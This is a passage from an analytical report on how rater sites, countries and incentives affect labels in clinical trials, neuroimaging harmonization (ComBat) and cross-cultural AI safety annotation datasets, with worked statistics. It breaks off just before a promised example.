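In *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010), site raters and centralized raters interviewed the same patients. Patients could enter the trial only if the site's rater scored them above 17 on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, but the centralized raters scored 35% of those admitted below 17. Patients on placebo improved by 7.52 points according to the site raters and by 3.18 according to the centralized raters. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so most of this gap came from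 differences in the starting scores.

The 35% probably overstates the inflation. Every score contains some error, and a cutoff tends to admit patients whose scores were too high by chance. A second rater would score them lower on average even if nobody had inflated anything. However, the site raters' scores were still higher a week later. Chance errors at entry would not explain this unless the raters remembered their first scores and stuck to them.

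Williams, Detke and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in an anxiety trial. Centralized raters would have excluded 63 of 122 patients. They recorded a 5.9-point improvement on placebo, compared with 9.3 points recorded by the site raters. Researchers in both studies worked for MedAvante, a company that sells centralized ratings.

A smaller improvement on placebo is useful only if the drug's effect then stands out more clearly. In the anxiety trial, neither method found a significant difference between drug and placebo. Targum, Wedel and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis between site-based and centralized ratings and patient self-ratings*, compared three sets of scores from one depression trial. The site raters' scores showed a significant benefit over placebo (p = 0.030), while the centralized raters' scores and the patients' own did not. At the start, patients also rated themselves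 as more depressed than the centralized raters did, so the centralized scores were not necessarily the accurate ones. (Patients who want to join a trial may exaggerate too.)

Khan, Faucett and Brown (2014), in *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials*, compared four trials at one research center, all scored by the same site raters. In two of the trials, the raters followed a structured interview and outside reviewers appraised the recordings. Results were worse in these two trials than in the two with less strict interviewing.

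| | Improvement on drug | Improvement on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, recorded interviews | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Traditional interviews | 13.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |

The trials with structured interviews also admitted only more severely depressed patients, and both groups were small (63 and 85 patients). The sponsor chose one interview method for each trial, so the comparison has only two trials per method, however many patients each trial enrolled. Khan and colleagues also describe a trial in which centralized raters found no significant advantage for escitalopram, an established antidepressant. This is weak evidence against the raters because more than half of the trials of approved antidepressants failed to distinguish the drug from placebo, according to *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry*.

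These studies give good reason to suspect that scores are inflated at trial entry, but they do not show that centralized raters measure a drug's effect better. A developer who moves labeling from several contractors to one central team would likewise get more uniform labels, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

### Training and drift

Trials also try to train all raters to the same standard. Jeglic, Kobak and colleagues, in *A novel approach to rater training and certification in multinational trials*, put 109 raters from 14 countries through a two-step certification on depression and anxiety scales. Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues, in *A new approach to rater training and certification*, covered applied interviewing skills as well as knowledge of the scoring rules. In *Rating the raters*, an expert listened to 104 recorded interviews from two depression trials and found them brief, cursory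 and below the expected quality.

*Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* notes that even well-trained raters often give the same patient a broad range of total scores. It also cites an analysis of 63 published papers, few of which examined or described the reliability of their ratings.

Raters may also change their standards after training, which trial researchers call rater drift. Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2020) note that few studies have measured it systematically, and they did so by comparing training data for the Hamilton scale from two points in time. In a randomized trial, drift mostly cancels out because both arms enroll patients over the same months. But if a developer has one model's responses rated in March and its successor's in September, and the raters become harsher in between, the new model will appear worse than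 it is.

### How ComBat adjusts a measurement

When the data already exist, researchers may use harmonization, a statistical adjustment that removes estimated site differences from pooled data. Brain imaging is one field that needs it. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, trained a classifier to identify which of 17 studies a brain scan came from, using only the volume and thickness of brain regions. It was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% by chance. Part of this accuracy reflects differences in who the studies recruited, since age and sex alone were enough to identify the study 37.9% of the time.

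The standard method for harmonizing such measurements is ComBat, which statisticians first developed for gene-expression data. It describes brain measure $v$ in person $k$ at site $j$ as

$$Y_{jkv} = \alpha_v + x_{jk}\beta_v + \gamma_{jv} + \delta_{jv}\,\varepsilon_{jkv}$$

The first two terms give the expected value for someone with this person's age, sex and other listed characteristics ($x$). The additive term $\gamma$ is a constant shift at the site, much like a rater's severity. The multiplicative term $\delta$ is how much the site stretches or compresses the spread of values, and $\varepsilon$ is individual variation.

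*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (Jodoin, Edde and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. As a hypothetical example, a scanner measures one part of a woman's cortex as 2.74 mm thick.

1. **Predict.** A regression on the data from all sites predicts 2.50 mm for a woman of her age, with a typical spread of 0.10 mm around the prediction.
2. **Standardize.** Her value is (2.74 − 2.50)/0.10 = 2.4 spreads above the prediction.
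3. **Estimate the site's shift.** The 16 people scanned at her site average 1.5 on this standardized scale. Their standard deviation, $\delta$, is 1.2.
4. **Steady the estimate.** Sixteen people are few, so the calculation also uses the site's shifts on all the other brain measures. These average 0.5, with a variance $\tau^2$ of 0.09. The steadied shift is a weighted average of the two figures:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma + \delta^2\,\bar\gamma}{n\tau^2+\delta^2} = \frac{1.44 \times 1.5 + 1.44 \times 0.5}{1.44+1.44} = 1.0$$

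5. **Adjust.** Subtract the shift, divide by the site's stretch, and convert back to millimeters:

$$Y^* = 0.10 \times \frac{2.4-1.0}{1.2} + 2.50 \approx 2.62 \text{ mm}$$

With 160 people at the site, the shift in step 4 would be 1.41, close to the site's own figure. ComBat steadies $\delta$ in a similar way, and because the two estimates depend on each other, it recalculates them in turn until they settle. (The example treats 1.2 as the settled value.)

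ComBat can work well at its intended task of removing site differences. Osika, Ebrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonization Benchmarking Tool for Neuroimaging Datasets*, found site differences at 43% of the points they tested in brain images from 836 children. A simpler rescaling reduced the figure to 27%, and after ComBat they detected none. They warn that their test was strict and may have missed remaining differences.

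### Where ComBat fails

Some differences between sites are real, and correcting for site can remove them too. If one site scanned young people and another scanned old people, giving both the same average would hide the effect of aging. When Wachinger and colleagues standardized each site's values separately, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the study fell from 69% to 43%, but the known link between brain volumes and age almost disappeared. ComBat had a similar effect when they gave it only the site. When they set it to preserve differences due to age and sex, the link survived, and the classifier could still identify the study 50% of the time.

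Jodoin and colleagues tested ComBat on data for which they knew the right answer. They took scans from 441 healthy people, altered some of them artificially, and checked whether ComBat could undo the change. It corrected shifts and stretches well, but it failed in several other situations:

- **Unequal slopes.** ComBat assumes that age has the same effect at every site. When a measure changed with age 1.8 times as fast at one site, ComBat left the difference in slope and misjudged the spread.
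- **Small samples.** With fewer than 8 people from a site, the correction fitted those people but not others from the same site. Reasonable results took 16 to 32 people.
- **Different populations.** Errors were much larger when one site had only men and the other only women, even with sex in the model. A site whose participants spanned only 10 or 20 years of age also gave a poor correction for everybody outside that range.

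ComBat also shifted the measurements of people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment into the normal range when the team estimated the correction from patients and healthy people together. Estimating it from healthy people alone kept the two groups distinct.

ComBat is also hard to use with growing datasets. Hoang, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributed Harmonization* that standard ComBat requires a new estimate from all sites whenever another one joins. Jodoin and colleagues recommend matching each site to one fixed reference site instead.

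Harmonized data can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose Site 1 scans 90 patients and 10 healthy people, Site 2 scans 10 patients and 90 healthy people, and individual values have a standard deviation of 1. Only comparisons within a site can separate the effect of illness from that of the scanner, and each comparison depends on a group of 10 people. The estimated difference between patients and healthy people has a standard error of 0.24. After a correction that preserves this difference, the data look like 100 patients and 100 healthy people from a single site, and an ordinary test uses a standard error of 0.14. If illness had no effect, that test would still give a significant result about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Keeping site as a variable in the final analysis avoids this error. If one site had scanned only patients and the other only healthy people, no analysis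 could separate the effects of illness and scanner, just as in a nested design.

The same false confidence could arise with labels if one contractor rated mostly the old model's responses, another rated mostly the new model's, and the developer harmonized the ratings and then ignored which contractor each one came from.

### What carries over to labels

Comparison within sites is the trial method that carries over best to preference data, because it works whatever causes sites to score differently. A developer can send both models' responses to every site, assign them at random and hide which model wrote which. Trials can also test raters on the same recorded patients, and a developer can similarly have every site rate a shared set of reference items.

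Incentives can inflate scores. A red-teamer who earns a bonus for each harmful response has a reason to call borderline responses harmful, much as a hospital recruiting for a trial has a reason to call borderline patients depressed. Psychiatric trials have dealt with this by using one measure to admit patients and another to evaluate the drug. A developer could assign the labeling to someone who earns no bonus.

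ICH also advises against letting one region dominate enrollment, since that region would then dominate the result. The equivalent for labels is a limit on each site's share of the data.

The standard training used in clinical trials is only partly applicable to preference annotation. If a developer has decided that a response giving a drug dose with a warning is safe, training can get every site to apply that rule. But if the goal is to learn which response people prefer, the same training may teach raters to report the developer's preference instead of their own. ICH recommends training to reduce differences between regions, but also warns that efforts to reduce variation may limit how widely the results apply.

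### Why a difference in preference is not a scanner error

The best argument for harmonizing labels is that some site differences are plainly unwanted. If one contractor's interface hides the end of long responses, its raters' dislike of those responses does not reflect their values, and a model trained on the uncorrected labels would learn a preference caused by the interface fault.

ComBat, however, treats any site difference that its listed characteristics don't explain as an artifact. This is often reasonable for brain scans, because the thickness of a person's cortex does not depend on the scanner. If two scanners give different measurements for the same person on the same day, at least one is wrong. Depression scores are less clear-cut, and ICH warns that people in different regions may understand a psychological scale differently. Annotators at two sites can have different preferences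 without either group making a mistake.

In the example of the woman whose parents expect her to move home, raters at one site might give the script for saying no an average of 4 out of 5, while raters at another give it 2. If we treat each response as a separate measure and both sites have the same number of ratings, a ComBat-style correction moves the averages toward 3. This helps if raters at the second site misread the instructions. But if they believe that adult children owe their parents care, the correction replaces two real opinions with one that neither group holds. Subtracting only each site's average severity across all items is safer because it preserves most of this disagreement. Even average severity can reflect values, though, such as when raters at one site have a stricter idea of harm.

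In principle, a developer could list raters' values among the characteristics to preserve, as Wachinger and colleagues did with age. The developer would have to measure those values and find enough variation in them within each site.

Another obstacle is that ComBat adjusts continuous measurements, and subtracting 0.4 from a choice such as "prefers A" has no meaning. A model of the probability of choosing A could include site terms, but that would be a different method. Step 4 of ComBat also relies on many measurements of the same people, whereas preference raters often judge different items and give one verdict on each.

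Clinical trials' approach to qualitative interactions is a better guide for preference labels than ComBat, because trial analysts look for the cause of a reversal before deciding how to handle it. A developer could clarify the instructions and have both sites rate the same responses again. If the gap closes, misunderstanding is a likely cause, as long as the new instructions did not tell raters which answer to give. If the gap remains, a difference in values becomes more plausible, and subtracting that difference would remove information the developer may want to keep.

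## Studies that give the same items to raters in several countries

If raters in two countries judge the same items, a difference between their labels cannot come from the items. Few datasets allow this comparison. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that report where raters come from and basic demographics such as age and gender. Eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified, and only four of those had a crossed design balanced by country. A fifth crossed study, not among those eight, had raters in Nigeria and India relabel an existing set of dialogues.

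Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked people in eight countries how bad they found different kinds of harmful content. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, had people in 21 countries rate how offensive social media comments were. CREHate, the dataset from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), has hate-speech labels from raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe DICES-990, for which raters in the United States and India judged conversations with a chatbot. *DIASAFETY-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, provides relabeled dialogues.

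| Dataset | Countries | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 8 | 1,696 | 66 types of harm | About 100 per country | Each country's main language |
| D3CODE | 21, in 8 regions | 4,309 | 4,554 comments | At least 3 per region | English |
| CREHate | 5 | About 1,000 | 1,580 posts | About 5 per country | English |
| DICES-990 | 2 | 173 | 990 conversations | 60–70 in total | English |
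| DIASAFETY-CC | 2 | 6 | 1,095 dialogues | 3 per country | English |

All five studies collected judgments of harm, hate or offensiveness, so they are direct evidence about safety labels but apply to preference labels only by analogy.

### Which harms countries rank differently

Jiang and colleagues recruited about 200 Facebook users in each of Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, through panels run by the survey company Qualtrics. Each participant judged a random half of 66 scenarios, such as seeing a post that calls people from a certain country insects. For each scenario, they said how much the person who posted the content should be fined and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

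Fines are not comparable when they are in different currencies and come from people with different ideas of what a large fine is. The team therefore rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. This removes the currency differences, but also most of the differences in how harsh people are overall. The study can therefore show which harms people in a country consider worse than others, but not reliably whether one country is stricter than another.

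The team then ranked the 66 harms in each country, with 1 as the most severe, and grouped them into topics. These are the countries that ranked some of the topics highest and lowest, by median rank:

| Topic | Ranked most severe | Ranked least severe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
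| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia, Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt, Turkey (61.5) |

Every country ranked clickbait last or second to last among the 66 harms, but the highest and lowest rankings for the sale of marijuana were 43 places apart. For 18 of the harms, the gap was at least 33 places, or half the list.

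Jiang and colleagues conclude that countries agree about the most and least severe harms and disagree about those in between. Averaging ranks produces part of this pattern, because a harm can have an average rank near 1 or 66 only if nearly every country puts it there, while a harm that some countries rank high and others low ends up in the middle. Chance also moves ranks more easily in the middle. On the curve the team fitted to the American averages, two harms ten places apart in the middle of the list differ by only about 25,000 on the 550,000-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 150,000 (an invented figure), the difference between two averages of 100 people would have a standard error of about 21,000, so a gap of ten places could easily be due to chance, though a gap of 40 places is much too large for that.

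Differences in values may not explain all the large gaps either. One of the two largest, a gap of 45 places, concerned the sexualization of minors, and a wide difference in values on that subject would be surprising. The scenarios came from American platforms' rules, and most participants saw them in translation. Jiang and colleagues warn that some scenarios may not have made sense everywhere. They also decline to guess at cultural reasons for any country's ranking.

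The countries' overall rankings were quite similar, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The team sorted the eight countries into five clusters and paired the United States with Brazil (0.88), but the American ranking was almost as close to that of the Philippines (0.84), which is in another cluster. The clusters are too indistinct to justify separate rules for groups of countries.

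### Comments that mention social groups

D3CODE uses individual comments rather than types of harm. Davani and colleagues took 4,554 comments from two public collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit. The original raters had disagreed on about half of these. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The team dropped anyone who failed a check that used plainly harmless comments.

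Comments that mentioned social groups divided the eight regions most. The standard deviation of the regional verdicts averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments that had divided the original raters, and 0.31 for moral comments.

The same team compared the regions' average ratings in a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). With the lowest answer counted as 0, the averages were 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and countries with historical ties to its culture). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the team allowed for age, gender or social status. The largest gap, 0.39 of a point, is modest compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings within these regions, which ran from about 1.2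 to 1.5.

CREHate covers three core English-speaking countries and two, Singapore and South Africa, where English is an official language but often not a person's first. The researchers relabeled 980 posts from an existing, largely North American collection and added 600 from the other four countries. According to Ajayi and colleagues' summary, raters in all five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and they disagreed on the rest because of different ideas of what counts as sarcasm and personal bias on divisive topics.

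### How much disagreement chance would produce

A country's verdict on a single comment in these datasets is the majority view of a handful of people. Such verdicts can differ even if the countries do not. Suppose that the same share of people in every country would call a comment offensive, and that each country's label is the majority vote of a few raters picked at random. The chance that all the countries give the same label is then:

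| Share who find it offensive, everywhere | 8 regions, 3 raters each | 5 countries, 5 raters each | 2 countries, 3 raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 96% | 95% |
| 70% | 14% | 41% | 66% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 50% |

The columns roughly match D3CODE, CREHate and DIASAFETY-CC. With eight regions and three raters in each, a comment that divides people evenly in every region will almost never get the same majority label in all eight, and 27% of the time the regions will split four against four.

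Davani and colleagues list several comments with such splits, including one that complains about transgender athletes. Raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive on balance, while those in India's cultural sphere, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. It is hard to name a value that the regions in either group share, and grouping the regions at random would produce similar lists.

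The comparison between kinds of comment has the same weakness. Comments about religion or sexual orientation may divide raters within every country, and regional majorities would then differ by chance more often than for other comments. A study could check for this by randomly splitting one country's raters into several groups and counting how often the groups' majorities differ. Judging whether CREHate's 56.2% is low requires the same benchmark.

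D3CODE supports the claim that raters in some regions give higher offensiveness ratings than raters in others, because the regional averages pool thousands of ratings and the chance variation in small panels largely cancels out. It gives much weaker support to any claim about how regions differ on a particular comment.

### Whether the differences come from values

D3CODE includes two checks on whether a region's higher ratings reflect its raters' values or only how they read "offensive" and use the scale.

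Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive language" that mentioned profanity, rudeness and the intent to insult, and the other half relied on their own idea of it. The definition reduced the gap between regions somewhat, but it should have removed most of the gap if regions differed only in how they understood the term. A test statistic that grows with the differences between regions was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. However, the definition uses words such as "rude" and "vulgar", which are still very open to interpretation.

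Participants also filled in a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically accounted for part of the regional differences. People who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average on Care had no significant effect, so a person's own values predicted the ratings better than those typical of their country.

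This result seems to show that values matter, but some of it could come from a habit of choosing high numbers. Raters with that habit will agree strongly with moral statements and also rate comments as very offensive. When Davani and colleagues sorted participants by their moral answers, the group that agreed most with all six concerns came mainly from India's cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. But only two of the six concerns accounted for regional differences, and a general habit should have shown up in all of them. I think the result supports a real but small role for values, though it is unknown how much of the result is due to scale use.

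### Chatbot conversations in the United States and India

Of these studies, DICES-990 uses the material most similar to what developers label for safety. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers in conversations of up to five turns. Raters then answered 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last response with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The ratings were collected in two rounds, four months apart.

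Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, analyzed the second round, in which 96 people from two recruitment pools took part. Both pools included raters in both countries, so the data can help to separate the region effect from the institution effect. The team recorded each rater's verdict on a conversation as 72 zeros and ones, three for each question, and calculated how far two raters' records differed. One different answer changes two of the 72 entries, so their results can be restated as the average number of questions, out of 24, on which two raters from the same group disagreed:

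| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 (32 raters) | 1.6 (12 raters) |
| India | 1.6 (40 raters) | 2.9 (12 raters) |

In both pools, raters in India disagreed with one another more than raters in the United States did. But the level of disagreement differed about as much between pools within a country as between countries within a pool. Aroyo and colleagues found a significant difference between countries but not between pools. Because one pool had only 24 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the pool is unimportant.

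These figures measure each group's consistency, not its strictness. They may not even show that American raters shared a clearer standard, because the distances are not corrected for chance agreement.

Raters also disagreed with their own earlier answers. Of the nineteen people who took part in both rounds, eleven changed at least ten of their answers to the same questions about the same conversations, and one of them changed 3,199. Any difference between countries has to be judged against this inconsistency within individual raters.

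Aroyo and colleagues do not report the difference between the two countries by topic. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, added a third round of ratings and modeled the effects of race, gender, age and education, but not of country. The largest differences they found were between rounds. The third round used new conversations and only American raters, so, as in other nested designs, the effect of the raters can't be separated from the effect of the conversations.

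### Dialogues relabeled in Nigeria and India

DIASAFETY is an English dataset of short exchanges, each a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, with a label of safe or unsafe. Ajayi and colleagues describe its original raters as Western. They had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India label its 1,095 test dialogues again and give a reason each time. The new raters called far more of them unsafe:

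| What is wrong with the unsafe responses | Dialogues | Unsafe, original labels | Unsafe, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or other expert advice | 259 | 36% | 81% |
| Agreement with a toxic prompt | 294 | 49% | 80% |
| Ignoring a risk | 193 | 49% | 89% |
| Biased opinion about a group | 221 | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 128 | 55% | 96% |

The written reasons help explain the gap. When a user made a racist remark and the chatbot called it a genius argument, the original label was "safe", but all six new raters disagreed. They also marked polite responses as unsafe when the chatbot didn't object to the user's swearing or prejudice. One wrote that the bot should have educated the user. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures think better of a person who confronts bad behavior than of one who tactfully ignores it.

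The two sets of labels differed in several ways besides culture, though. The first two categories in the table make up half of the dialogues. Their original labels came from automatic classifiers, and people had checked only 200 of them, so those rows largely compare people with software. The new raters also had individual training and feedback on their reasons. A dialogue counted as unsafe if three of the six raters called it unsafe, so every tie became "unsafe". The biased-opinion row does not depend on classifiers, and its jump from 44% to 99% is too large for ties to explain, but the training could still account for much of it.

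The comparison between Nigeria and India is cleaner because both groups had the same instructions at the same time. Their majority labels had a correlation of 0.50 with each other, but lower correlations with the original labels (0.33 for Nigeria and 0.22 for India). But the three Nigerian raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the Indian raters. With so little agreement among three people, their majority vote cannot represent a Nigerian view of safety.

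### Whom a country's raters represent

Raters who can take part in an international study are rarely typical of their country. Four of Ajayi and colleagues' six volunteers lived outside the country they were born in, and all six had university degrees. Jiang and colleagues' participants were Facebook users who belonged to survey panels. In D3CODE, more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country, and China also had by far the lowest offensiveness ratings. Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or this particular group of people. (The regional differences remained when they left China out.)

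D3CODE also accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well. That includes nearly everyone in Australia but only a minority in Brazil or Egypt, probably a well-educated one. Fluent English readers in those countries may have views closer to American ones, which would make countries look more alike than they are. They may also miss slang and irony, which would make countries look more different than they are.

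Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe marked about 6% of comments as ones they did not understand, compared with 2–4% elsewhere. Raters in other regions may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and may have guessed instead. The team removed the "I do not understand" answers but could not remove guesses.

Jiang and colleagues translated the items, which avoids filtering raters by fluency, but a translated scenario may be milder or harsher than the original. A crossed design then keeps the items constant only to the extent that the translations are faithful.

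A crossed design also requires someone to choose items that all the raters can judge. Many D3CODE comments concern American politics, and Davani and colleagues note that English data contains less of the offensive material specific to other regions. Such a study may show how Indians and Americans differ over comments about American Christians but miss how they differ over caste. CREHate partly addresses this by including 600 posts from outside the United States.

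Finally, if the recruitment company or its local partner changes with the country, an apparent region effect may be an institution effect. Of the five datasets, only DICES-990 reports two recruitment pools that each cover both countries, and in that dataset the pool seemed to matter about as much as the country.

### Preferences collected across countries

International preference datasets exist, but their designs make countries harder to compare. The best known is PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected about 8,000 live conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants chose the topics and scored the models' replies. As Saakyan and colleagues point out, each person rated only their own conversations, so every item has only one rater.

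PRISM is therefore an extreme case of a nested design. If participants in Kenya give lower scores than participants in Norway, the Kenyans may be harsher raters or may have asked harder questions. Comparing replies within one Kenyan's conversation removes the effect of harshness, but it does not show whether a Norwegian would have chosen differently between the same two replies.

People in many countries talked to the same models in PRISM, so a researcher could check whether Kenyans and Norwegians, for example, rank them in the same order. This would be weak evidence about whether their standards differ. If a model handles farming questions well and hiking questions badly, its rank could differ between countries because people brought up different topics, even if everybody judged replies by the same standard. PRISM is better suited to showing what people in different places want to discuss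 with a chatbot, which a study with fixed items cannot show.

Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains almost 200,000 comparisons made in several languages by people in five countries. The team found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of current language models do. The study's main lesson for crossed designs is its finding that the usual way of generating responses gives raters candidates too similar to reveal this variation. The team therefore deliberately generated sets of responses that differed from one another.

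In the example of the woman whose parents expect her to move home, a model might produce two responses that both help her say no, one warmer than the other. Raters in every country could prefer the warmer one. The study would then record agreement between countries, even if raters in some countries would have preferred a response about family duty had one been offered.

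## How much disagreement comes from region, person, item and task

Average ratings differ between countries, but people from the same town can also disagree about a comment. To judge how much a site's location matters, a developer has to compare differences between regions with differences between people within a region and between items. Saakyan and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on all eight safety datasets they found by searching major AI conferences and following citations from well-known datasets. Only one of the eight original studies had used a multilevel model, and none had allowed for all the standard demographic characteristics at once.

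### Adding culture to a model of ratings

Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by cultural zone, using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to parents, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The zones also reflect history and religion, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone. When a dataset recorded raters' country of birth or longest residence, the team used that to place them, since recent immigrants may not share local values.

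In simplified form, the model of the rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + d_i + c_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $d_i$ is the effect of the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, and $c_i$ is the effect of the rater's cultural zone. $u_i$ is the rater's personal severity after accounting for those effects, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to receive high ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. For yes-or-no labels, the model predicts the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of a rating.

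The team fitted the model without the zone term $c_i$ and then with it. If zones matter, adding $c_i$ improves the fit by more than chance would explain. It also reduces the variance of $u_i$, because some of what looked like personal severity is shared by people in the same zone.

| Dataset | Do zones rate the same items? | Fall in rater variance | Significantly better fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames (stereotypes in generated images) | No | 18.5% | Yes |
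| DICES-990 | Yes | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3CODE | Yes | 4.8% | Yes |
| Harm severity survey | Yes | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | Partly, 97% of raters from one zone | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Yes | 1.1% | Yes |
| PRISM | No | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE (harm in generated images) | Yes, but not balanced by zone | None | No |

Adding cultural zone to demographics improved prediction in six of the eight datasets, but the average fall in rater variance was only 4.6%. Without CulturalFrames, the average is 2.7%. That dataset has a nested design, so if image generators stereotype some cultures more than others, the model may attribute differences between images to the raters who judged them. Demographics also explain little of the rater variance, reducing it by an average of 5.3% on their own, compared with 5.1% for zones on their own.

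### How the variance divides

Rater variance is only part of the total. The variances that Saakyan and colleagues report for their simplest models, before they added demographics or culture, give this approximate division:

| Dataset | Items and topics | Raters' overall severity | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| D3CODE | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| DICES-990 | 22% | 41% | 37% |

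(Rounding takes the CREHate row to 101%. For the two datasets with yes-or-no labels, the size of "everything else" follows from a standard assumption of the model.)

When the team added only cultural zone to these models, it explained 5.2% of the rater variance in D3CODE (about 1% of the total variance) and 7.6% in DICES-990 (about 3% of the total).

These shares depend heavily on which items a study includes. D3CODE selected many of its comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so their average ratings differ less than those of randomly chosen comments would. Adding clearly harmless items, such as recipes, and clearly harmful ones, such as bomb-making instructions, would raise the items' share even if every rater's standards stayed the same.

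"Everything else" includes both careless mistakes and each person's particular reaction to each item. Separating the two would require repeated ratings of the same item by the same person.

This category also hides part of the region effect. The model allows a zone to be harsher or milder overall, but not harsher about blasphemy and milder about swearing. A zone that differed in this way could still have the same average severity as the others, and the model would then show no effect of culture. The figures of 1% and 3% therefore measure only regional differences in overall severity, not in reactions to particular items.

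### How 3% of the variance changes many labels

A gap between regions can change verdicts even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that raters in India were harsher than raters in the United States by 1.05 on the log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.75) on the 306 DICES-990 conversations that experts had graded for harm. A difference of $d$ between the averages of two equally sized groups adds $d^2/4$ to the variance, which here is about 0.28 out of a total of 8.8, or 3%. The share looks small partly because the formula squares the gap.

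For a conversation that the experts graded as extremely harmful, the model's estimated probability of an "unsafe" rating is 30% for a typical American rater and 55% for a typical Indian rater. This difference is enough to reverse the majority verdict.

Of the 990 conversations, a majority of the American raters called 127 unsafe, while a majority of the Indian raters called 223 unsafe. A developer who replaced the American raters with the Indian raters would therefore get about three-quarters more conversations labelled unsafe, even though country explains only about 3% of the variance in individual labels.

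This is direct evidence about safety labels only, since a constant difference in severity cancels out of preference labels.

### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also counted items that raters from one culture would call unsafe and everyone else would call safe. To do this, they divided the cultural map into four quadrants by the signs of the two value scores, so that one quadrant, for example, combines traditional and survival values.

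Their rule first estimates how likely it is that most people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe. It starts by treating every possible share of people as equally likely and then updates on the votes. With three raters, the probability of an "unsafe" majority in the quadrant is 0.94 if all three say "unsafe", 0.69 if two do, 0.31 if one does and 0.06 if none do. If $H_q$ is this probability for quadrant $q$, the item's score for that quadrant is

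$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1-H_r)$$

The score for quadrant $q$ is the probability that $q$ would call the item unsafe while all the other quadrants would call it safe. The team calls an item culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. In D3CODE, for example, a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offended none of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant.

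The rule flagged 13.9% of items in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3CODE and 3.0% in the harm severity survey. In NLPositionality, only nine items had enough raters, and the rule flagged one. The average across the six datasets was 10.5%. It fell to 3.4% when the team required a score above 0.7, and to 0.4% when they required one above 0.9.

The rule requires only three votes per quadrant, so chance can produce many of these flags. Suppose that two quadrants have three raters each and that the same share of people in both would call an item unsafe. No item is then culturally sensitive, but the rule still flags some:

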